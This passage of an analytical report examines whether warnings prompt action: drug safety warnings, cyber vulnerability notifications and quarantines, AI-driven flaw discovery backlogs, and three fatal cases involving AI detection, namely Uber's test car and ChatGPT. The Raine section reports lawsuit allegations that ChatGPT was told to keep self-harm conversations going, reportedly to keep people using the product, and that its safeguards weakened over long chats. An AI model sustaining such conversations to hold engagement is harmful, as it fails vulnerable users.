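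Other warnings have had much larger effects. A systematic review by Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) found that a warning's effect depended on what the FDA asked doctors to do. According to the summary of that review in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013), advice to monitor patients more closely had little effect, but advice to avoid a drug in a particular group of patients often reduced its use, especially if the warning specified what prescribers should do.

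Guthrie and colleagues studied two British warnings about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. Doctors often prescribe these drugs to control disturbed behaviour, but the drugs bring little benefit and raise the risk of stroke and death. A 2009 estimate attributed about 1,800 deaths a year in the United Kingdom to such prescribing. The study used records from 87 Scottish general practices between 2001 and 2011.

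| | March 2004 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letter marked urgent to all healthcare professionals | Bulletin with limited circulation |
| Drugs covered | Mainly risperidone and olanzapine | All antipsychotics |
| Advice | Do not use these two drugs for behavioural symptoms; review current patients | Weigh the risks carefully before treating |
| Immediate change in share of patients on antipsychotics | Down 5.9 percentage points | None |
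| Trend before | Rising by 0.6 points a quarter | Almost flat |
| Trend afterwards | Almost flat | Falling by 0.4 points a quarter |

After the 2004 letter, doctors took more patients off the drugs and started fewer new patients on them. The 2009 bulletin had no measurable effect on how many patients stopped taking the drugs, but doctors gradually started fewer new patients on them. This fits the advice, since only the 2004 letter told doctors to review the people they were already treating. The bulletin may also have contributed to the fall in the share of patients on antipsychotics, from 18.4% to 13.5% over the next two years.

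Regulators usually warn everyone at once, so studies of drug warnings rarely have a comparison group of doctors who weren't warned. Guthrie and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and measured how far prescribing departed from it. A sudden fall just after an urgent letter is fairly convincing evidence that the letter caused it. A slow decline could more easily have other causes, such as the guidance on antipsychotics that several other bodies issued around 2009. Regulators could learn more by sending different versions of a warning to randomly chosen groups of doctors, as long as every version described the danger.

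In Spain, a warning seems to have achieved less than restrictions on prescribing. Spain has approved fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids, but many doctors prescribed it more widely. In February 2018, the Spanish medicines agency reminded them of the approved use and warned of abuse and dependence. Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues tracked supplies to pharmacies in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife, where consumption was about twice the national average (*Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*, 2026).

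In the second half of 2018, fentanyl consumption was 2.8% higher than in the first half. In April 2019, the regional health service changed its electronic prescribing system so that doctors had to link each new fentanyl prescription to an approved use. Consumption then began to fall. The decline paused in early 2021 and resumed after July, when the national health ministry required a check before pharmacies could dispense the drug to new patients. Annual consumption in the province fell by 55% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 34% nationally.

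Pozuelo and colleagues conclude that the alert had limited impact, but they had no data from before it. National consumption had more than doubled between 2010 and 2016. If consumption was still rising in Tenerife in early 2018, the alert may have helped to stop the growth. The evidence for the restrictions is stronger because consumption fell after each one, though not everywhere. On El Hierro, it rose more than fourfold, perhaps because the island has only about 11,000 people and a few patients can change the figures.

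The alert asked doctors to remember a rule, while the new software made them apply it each time they started a patient on fentanyl.

### Whether patients are better off

Pozuelo and colleagues measured how much fentanyl pharmacies received. They did not measure how many people became dependent on it, and they could not tell whether doctors had switched to other opioids or whether some cancer patients went without pain relief they needed. In Scotland, prescribing of sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and antidepressants rose briefly after the 2004 letter, although Guthrie and colleagues found no lasting switch to these drugs. A fall in prescriptions is better evidence of reduced harm than a new label, but patients' outcomes also depend on what they take instead.

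*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used records from the health system for US military veterans to measure both prescriptions of anaemia drugs and patients' health. The drugs, epoetin and darbepoetin, stimulate the body to make red blood cells, and doctors gave them to cancer patients whose chemotherapy had caused anaemia. In 2007, the FDA added boxed warnings about blood clots and early death, and in 2010 it required a risk management programme that included patient consent.

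Among veterans with this type of anaemia, use of epoetin fell from 22% in 2005 to 1% in 2012, and use of darbepoetin fell from 11% to 1%. Use of both drugs was already falling before 2007, but it dropped further around the time of the boxed warnings. Hoque and colleagues found no evidence that blood clots or deaths decreased.

The warnings may still have been useful. In pooled trials, 7.5% of cancer patients taking the drugs had blood clots, compared with 4.9% of other patients. If 22% of patients stopped taking them, the overall rate of clots would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes in cancer care. But the veterans' records do show that the drop in prescriptions would be a misleading measure of lives saved.

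Doctors can also respond strongly to a warning that turns out to be wrong. Varenicline helps people stop smoking. In November 2007, eighteen months after approving it, the FDA warned of reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. In 2016, a large randomised trial found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

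Desai and colleagues found that the number of veterans using varenicline fell by 68.7% in the year after the 2008 advisory, from 32,581 a quarter to 10,182. Prescriptions through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38.0%. The veterans' health system faced pressure from newspaper reports and a congressional hearing. It had also issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess patients' suicide risk before prescribing the drug. These extra measures probably explain the larger fall, so the more forceful response also deprived more patients of a useful drug.

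Many smokers switched treatments. The number of veterans using nicotine replacement rose by 32.1% in the same year, but varenicline is more effective. Desai and colleagues estimated what would have happened if varenicline use had stayed at its 2008 level until 2016. They calculated that 411,712 more veterans would have taken the drug and that an extra 4.99% of them, or 20,544 people, would have stopped smoking. Using death rates from a study of a stop-smoking programme, they estimated that these missed chances to quit could have led to 454 deaths.

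This figure is speculative, as the researchers acknowledge. They counted patients again in each quarter in which they took the drug, so they may have overestimated how many people missed treatment. A British study that followed patients for two years found no difference in deaths between users of varenicline and users of nicotine replacement. But varenicline use had been growing quickly before the advisory and might have continued to rise. The estimate also leaves out heart attacks, strokes and other illnesses that were not fatal during the period. The number of deaths is very uncertain, but the warnings probably did some harm.

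The FDA did not necessarily make a mistake in 2007. It had alarming reports about a new drug and no large trial to check them against, and if the danger had been real, people would have died while the agency waited for proof. The greater problem was that more than eight years passed between the first warning and the trial that contradicted it. When a regulator acts on a weak signal, somebody needs to be responsible for testing the signal quickly and for reversing the action if it was wrong. Even reversing the action may not undo its effect. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, 18,909 veterans a quarter were using varenicline, little more than half the number at the peak.

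## The record of cyber threat warnings

Whoever notices a cyber security threat usually has no power over the computers at risk, whereas a drug regulator can at least change a label or withdraw a product. Security researchers, companies and governments share *threat intelligence*, which is information about attacks and the weaknesses that attackers use. Some of it consists of indicators, traces that point to an attacker, such as the internet address of a computer that controls infected machines. Other warnings describe vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that could let an attacker in. These warnings list the affected product and any available patch, which is code that repairs the flaw.

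A patch protects a computer only after the software's developer has written it and the computer's owner has installed it. A researcher who finds a vulnerable server normally can't install the patch for the owner, because changing someone else's computer without permission is illegal in many countries and could break a service that people rely on. The researcher therefore warns the owner, who didn't ask for the warning, may not know which machines have the flaw, and has other work to do.

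This makes repair slow, but it also makes warnings easier to study than they are in medicine. Researchers can often check remotely whether an owner has repaired a server, and they can randomly choose which owners to warn first.

### Warning the owners of vulnerable servers

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts connections to websites, announced a flaw known as Heartbleed, which could expose passwords and encryption keys stored in a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were initially vulnerable.

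The largest sites needed only the news to repair the flaw. All but five of the top 100 had done so within a day, and all of the top 500 within two days. Progress then slowed, and almost two months after the announcement, 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

Many repairs were also incomplete. Someone might have copied a site's encryption key before the repair, so the site needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves its identity to browsers. Of the sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

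Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They left out devices with built-in software, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines, because operators probably could not repair many of them. The researchers randomly divided 4,648 contacts into two groups and warned one on 28 April and the other on 7 May.

Just before the second group received its emails, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had repaired at least one server, compared with 26.8% in the second. The warning had therefore increased the share of contacts who acted by 47%. The second group caught up after its own emails, and about 57% of each group eventually acted. A contact counted as having acted after repairing a single server, so these figures don't measure how many servers became safe.

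All seventeen operators who answered a survey had known about Heartbleed before the email arrived. They had already repaired some machines, but had missed others or did not directly control them. The sample is small and, because respondents chose to answer, probably unusual. Still, their answers suggest that the emails helped by identifying particular machines, since operators already knew about the danger from general publicity.

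Operators responded less to flaws that had not been in the news. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, emailed operators about industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls with gaps, and servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. Detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. After two weeks, control system operators who received one were three times as likely to have fixed something as those who received nothing. The ratio for firewalls was 2.4, although the researchers estimated the comparison from scans made before they sent the emails.

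These ratios look impressive because so few unwarned operators fixed anything. Even in the most successful group, at most 18% of contacts fixed anything. The emails had no significant effect on the servers used for flooding, whose operators had often ignored earlier warnings. Sending the same email again did not help. Fewer than 40% of the recipients who followed a link to detailed instructions then fixed anything.

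Li and colleagues also sent some of their lists to US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, and asked it to pass them on to its counterparts abroad. Operators covered by these lists made no more repairs than operators who received no warning. One national team told the researchers that it had received nothing from US-CERT. Sending warnings to an official body therefore does not necessarily lead to a response, even if passing on warnings is part of that body's job.

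Finding the right person to warn remains difficult. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes growth in the number of flaws and affected parties, and identifies finding reliable contact details at that scale as an unsolved problem. In the Heartbleed experiment, about one in nine of the first emails bounced. Better addresses would solve only part of the problem, because some visitors read the instructions and did nothing.

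### Cutting off infected devices

An internet provider can do more than a researcher who can only send emails, because it can restrict a customer's connection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of such restrictions with a European provider. The customers had cameras and other household devices infected with Mirai, malicious software that uses them to attack other computers.

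The provider put 40 customers in quarantine, emailed another 40 and left 43 alone for 14 days. Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 approved sites, including their webmail and bank. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could end the quarantine by filling in a form saying what they had done about the infection, but the provider withdrew this option from customers who were repeatedly quarantined.

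After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the infection, compared with 77% of those sent an email and 74% of those sent no warning. The median infection lasted 26 hours with quarantine, 74 hours with an email and 66 hours with no warning. The emails had no detectable effect, though a trial with about 40 people in each group could easily miss a small one.

Most infections cleared up even when customers received no warning, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. A provider that looked only at its quarantined customers would have seen 92% of them get rid of the infection and might have credited quarantine for all of it. Judging by the comparison group, quarantine accounted for about 18 of those percentage points, or one extra clean customer for every five or six quarantined.

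*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán et al., 2019), a study of 1,688 customers with vulnerable servers, also found the highest repair rate among quarantined customers. Email warnings did better than in the Mirai trial, although many of the unwarned customers' servers had been vulnerable only briefly.

| Study | Measure | No warning | Email | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, Heartbleed | Contacts that repaired at least one server within 8 days | 26.8% | 39.5% | Not tested |
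| Çetin and colleagues, Mirai | Customers free of infection after 14 days | 74% | 77% | 92% |
| Çetin and colleagues, vulnerable servers | Customers who fixed the problem | Over half | 76% | 87% |

Quarantine makes the warning hard to overlook and gives the customer a strong reason to act. It also contains the device, so an infected camera can do little damage even if its owner ignores the message. The Mirai trial can't separate these effects. Clearer instructions seem to have mattered less. Before the trial, the provider used a quarantine page full of technical terms, and 88% of customers who saw it were free of infection after 14 days. The figure for customers who saw a simpler version was 92%, which is not a significant difference. In interviews, many customers had misunderstood the problem, and some had run antivirus software on a computer to remove an infection from a different device.

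The provider could quarantine only customers it knew were infected. It relied on reports from a non-profit group, which on a typical day covered about a tenth of the infected devices that the researchers could see through another source. Better detection would have been valuable because the provider already had a working response. That response also had limits, since the quarantine occasionally filled up and the provider then had to send an email instead.

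Çetin and colleagues expect quarantine to be hard to extend because providers have little incentive to use it. They have to deal with annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whose computers the infected devices would have attacked. A company that hosts an AI system can similarly suspend a user's account, and may have a similar reason not to. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the researchers who emailed server owners, because it can warn people running the model but can't cut them off.

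### Sharing indicators of attack

Since 2016, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has shared indicators through a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants receive indicators in a form that software can read, and can send back their own. Ideally, when one organisation detects an attacker, the others can block that attacker before the next attempt.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has examined the programme several times. An early report found that the number of participants and the volume of indicators had grown, but that CISA had made little progress in improving the quality of what it shared. The inspector general attributed this to a shortage of staff, delays in receiving technical standards, and the small number of participants who contributed indicators. A later report, covering 2019 and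 2020, found that participation and volume had risen again but that the information was still "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

Quality matters because a recipient has to decide what to do with each indicator. An internet address alone doesn't show what the attacker was doing or whether the attacker still uses it. Blocking the address could cut off legitimate customers, and investigating it takes staff time. Many such indicators can add to recipients' work without giving them anything they can act on.

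The number of indicators shared also fell, by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report* reports that participants fell from 304 to 135 over the same period. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the inspector general as attributing the drop in indicators to one important federal agency, which stopped contributing because of security concerns about transferring its data. The programme had depended heavily on that agency, and nobody could compel it to continue.

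By September 2025, the 2015 law behind the programme was about to expire. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had not settled how to keep the service running afterwards.

None of these figures measures how many attacks the programme stopped. A 93% drop would have left recipients much less safe if they had been using the indicators to block attackers, but it would have made little difference if they had ignored most of them. The inspectors' complaints about quality make it plausible that recipients ignored most of the indicators, but CISA would need to know what recipients did with the information to be sure.

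### Deadlines for repairing known flaws

CISA also publishes a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers are already using. The list narrows the work, since most flaws are never used in a known attack. When CISA launched it in November 2021, it issued a directive requiring federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, usually within two or three weeks for recent flaws. CISA strongly recommended that businesses and state and local governments do the same (CISA, 2021), but it could not require them to.

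Organisations in general have been slow to repair the listed flaws. Two CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cited Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, reported in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines for repairing listed flaws.

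The comparison is consistent with the duty working. But the duty was not assigned at random, and federal agencies also receive direct help from CISA. Bitsight also observes only systems that are visible from the internet. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the quarantine trial, though it supports the same conclusion.

According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress under the directive but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. If the directive did speed up repairs, it was probably because it named who was responsible and made them account for delays. CISA can scan for vulnerable servers, so they are harder to explain away than nurses' absences in Rajasthan.

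In June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which also revokes an earlier directive on internet-accessible systems, according to ExecutiveGov. The list continues, but whether a flaw is on it is now one of four factors that determine how quickly an agency must act. The others are whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain.

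Agencies must deal with the most dangerous combinations within three days and check whether an attacker has already got in, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). That deadline helps only if a patch or some other protection exists.

According to CISA (2026), the new directive also aims to have agencies repair high-risk flaws quickly while deferring action on lower-risk ones. This is a sensible way to use a fixed number of staff, provided that CISA ranks the flaws correctly, though an attacker may still exploit a flaw that an agency has deferred.

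It is too early to judge the directive's results. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare and offered to help them decide which flaws to repair first. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for companies to adopt matching rules.

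### The warning that Equifax received

A company can fail to act on a good warning even when a patch is available and it has set its own deadline. In March 2017, the Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, an American credit reporting company, about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software for building web applications. The developers had already released a patch. Equifax's security staff sent the warning to more than 400 people the next day and told them to install the patch within 48 hours.

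According to a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, Equifax's mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the patch on one vulnerable system did not receive the message. Equifax scanned its network a week later, but the scan missed that system. Attackers began using the flaw to steal data in May and continued for 76 days. The company had equipment that inspected network traffic, but part of it had stopped working because a digital certificate had expired months earlier. Staff noticed the attack as soon as they renewed the certificate in July. By then, the attackers had taken personal data on about 147 million people.

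Equifax had a clear rule, the authority to repair its own system, and about two months to do it. But it lacked a reliable way to get the warning to the right person and check that they had acted. The heart monitoring trial failed in a similar way, with about a quarter of alerts never reaching a doctor.

Such warnings may not often go astray, since investigators rarely examine the occasions on which a similar email led someone to install a patch.

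### AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software took an expert a lot of time until AI models recently made it much easier. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first report on the project, states that the organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them.

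Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies and governments depend on this software, but its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported to them. Openwall (2026) records the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
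|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At these rates, the backlog of unpatched flaws will keep growing, like the queue at the company whose alerts outnumbered its reviewers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, so the totals are not strictly comparable. The company may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

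In May, Anthropic gave a more reassuring reason for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, but the backlog had not cleared. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been patched after more than five months. The true share could be higher if many of the May reports were duplicates, or lower if some of the patches were for newer reports.

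False alarms explain only a little of this. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws that the models had found, and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real. But that 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a maintainer might reasonably leave alone. Outside firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, sometimes at the maintainers' own request. In those cases, the maintainer has to work out whether the flaw is real before repairing it.

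Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches and were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Slower reporting delays telling maintainers about serious flaws that Anthropic already knows about, but faster reporting can make the most urgent flaw hard to notice among hundreds of others. Anthropic tries to manage this by reporting serious flaws first and taking each project's workload into account.

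Organisations that search their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to the fact that they were repairing their own code. A business that looks for flaws has usually set aside staff to fix them, so the comparison partly reflects who chose to take part. It also does not account for any differences in how difficult the flaws were. But the result is consistent with the quarantine trial, because repairs were more common when the organisation that found the problem could also act on it.

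Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that outsiders could not check the company's data. He also disputed the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding, so when it later releases the details of a flaw, outsiders can confirm that it has not altered them. Most of the findings are still secret, however, for good reason.

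### Publishing a flaw that nobody has repaired

Some people who read a vulnerability notice want to exploit the flaw, whereas a diner who learned about a dirty kitchen from Los Angeles's restaurant grades could only stay away. If no patch exists, publishing the notice gives attackers new information while owners may be able to do little except switch the system off, so even an accurate notice can do more harm than good.

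Publishing the details of a software flaw remains risky after a patch comes out, because many owners take weeks to install it. The software industry's usual convention, which Anthropic follows, is for the finder to keep the details private for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, for about 45 days after the patch.

Outsiders can respond quickly when a flaw is announced. Durumeric and colleagues examined stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server. They found no attempts to use the Heartbleed flaw before its announcement, but the first attempt came less than 22 hours after it. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. About two-thirds came from public services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable, so many were probably harmless. The stored traffic covered only some periods and a few networks, so someone could have used the flaw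 without appearing in it.

The same announcement led the top 500 sites to repair the flaw within two days. Publication therefore helped both attackers and defenders, and the outcome depended on who acted first. Large companies with security staff on duty could usually act before widespread attacks began, but an operator who took a month was exposed to attackers who had learned of the flaw from the announcement.

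Private warnings can give defenders a head start. Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 and patched its own servers that day, 17 days before the public announcement. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other companies, also received private warnings and installed patches before the announcement, so they could protect many sites without alerting attackers to the flaw. Project Glasswing uses the same approach on a larger scale, letting its partners search for and repair flaws before models of similar ability become widely available.

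The benefit of an early warning depends on who receives it. Several makers of the Linux operating system heard about Heartbleed less than a day before the public did. Others, including Ubuntu, heard nothing in advance, and neither did the network equipment makers Cisco and Juniper. Durumeric and colleagues believe this poor coordination delayed repairs. Telling more companies would have protected more users but would also have made a leak more likely. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which left many smaller organisations waiting for someone else to repair the software they use.

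Secrecy also protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. The Finnish security company Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently on 2 April, twelve days after Google did. In Anthropic's ledger, the security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had probably found at least some of them. If maintainers can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well. This becomes more likely as more people gain access to capable models, so each unreported flaw in the backlog becomes more dangerous over time.

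The 90-day limit is meant to stop companies from ignoring private warnings indefinitely. A company that delays will have to explain itself to customers when the flaw becomes public. Breach notification laws rely on a similar fear of embarrassment. The threat of publication can make a negligent company assign more engineers to the problem, but it can't give a volunteer more time. If the limit expires before an overworked maintainer has written a patch, publication puts the software's users at risk.

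A finder can reduce that risk by sending a tested patch with each report. The maintainer still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything, and every user still has to install it, but the slowest step would no longer depend entirely on the maintainer, who has the least time.

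## Three cases in which an AI system detected danger and people still died

In these three cases, unlike with most cyber security warnings, the company whose software detected the danger also ran the product, so it could do much more than send a warning. Uber's test car detected a pedestrian in Arizona. OpenAI's software flagged messages from a teenager in California and, in a separate case, the account of a future killer in Canada.

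This section includes these cases because people died, so they can help show where a response failed, but not how often responses fail. They also can't show that a better response would have saved anyone, since nobody can rerun the events. The evidence is uneven too. Federal investigators had data from the Uber car, whereas much of the public evidence about the two ChatGPT cases comes from lawsuits and from OpenAI, which is being sued.

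### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

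| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software identified a bicycle fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay before braking |
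| 0.2 | The delay ended, the car began to slow down and an alert sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour |

The car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

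Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise the car would slow gradually and sound an alert.

At 44 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 seconds' warning to stop before reaching an obstacle. The software probably identified the emergency too late for the car to stop. But if the car had braked that hard immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at less than 20 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force. Pedestrians usually survive a collision at that speed.

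The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator to respond to danger. She had the authority to brake and a working brake pedal, but she had been watching a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The alert came far too late to help her, and the software was not permitted to brake hard. Uber had weakened the automatic response to reduce the harm from false positives, without making sure that the operator could replace it.

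The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras inside the cars could have shown Uber that operators were using their phones, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

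Uber suspended its road tests for about nine months. It then removed the delay, let the software brake hard to soften a collision it could not avoid, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in the car. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, Uber announced the sale of its automated driving division to Aurora, a competitor. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

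Automated taxis now carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so their software has to respond to emergencies itself. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs such taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. The company was studying its own product, and the study covers too few miles to compare deaths. But it suggests that software with full control of the brakes can protect pedestrians well.

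An automatic response can also make an accident worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked but hit her. Its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

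### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he came to confide in the chatbot about his distress, that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that the number of messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold.

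According to the complaint, OpenAI's classifiers, which score messages for signs of danger, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped the conversations. No court has yet ruled on the plaintiffs' figures.

A confidence score for one message is weak evidence, since a person might be writing a story or asking about a friend. Twenty-three high scores from one account over a few months would be much harder to explain away. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a single message can seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something more serious. A system that scores each message separately will miss that pattern unless a person or program combines the scores.

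When Raine died, OpenAI had no procedure for alerting his parents to the danger. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that later in 2025, if a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers read the conversation and could inform the police. If users wrote about hurting themselves, the chatbot was supposed to acknowledge their feelings and direct them to help. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The response to a suicidal user therefore depended mainly on the chatbot, and OpenAI admitted that the chatbot's safeguards could become less reliable during long interactions.

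The system lacked a person other than the user to alert and a rule for when to contact them. The family's lawyers also claim that until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that it then told the model to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. They say OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. There could also be a good reason for it, because a flat refusal may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. But a company that tells its chatbot to continue such conversations has a greater need for a way to bring in a person.

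OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) that the company told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

This defence and the family's figures could both be accurate. OpenAI's software might have flagged hundreds of messages while the chatbot repeatedly recommended help. If so, the response went only to the person in danger, and it stayed the same after dozens of attempts had failed. Even if his earlier suicidal thoughts, rather than ChatGPT, were the main cause of his death, a warning from OpenAI might have given his family a chance to intervene.

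Extending such warnings to every user would be a large task. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people a week. If one reviewer could assess 50 people a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need nearly 5,000 reviewers to assess each person once. It would have to rank the cases, and some people in real danger would probably fall below the cut-off.

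OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Raine's death. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or phone notification if its software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI shares only the information parents need to support their child's safety. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to let adults choose a trusted contact who would receive similar notifications.

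These changes supply the kind of recipient for warnings that was missing in 2025, but only for families who set up the controls. A teenager whose parents have never heard of the controls gets no extra protection, and neither does an adult with nobody to name as a recipient. OpenAI called families' use of the controls "encouraging" without saying how many had linked their accounts, how many notifications it had sent or what parents did next. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the notifications have prevented any deaths.

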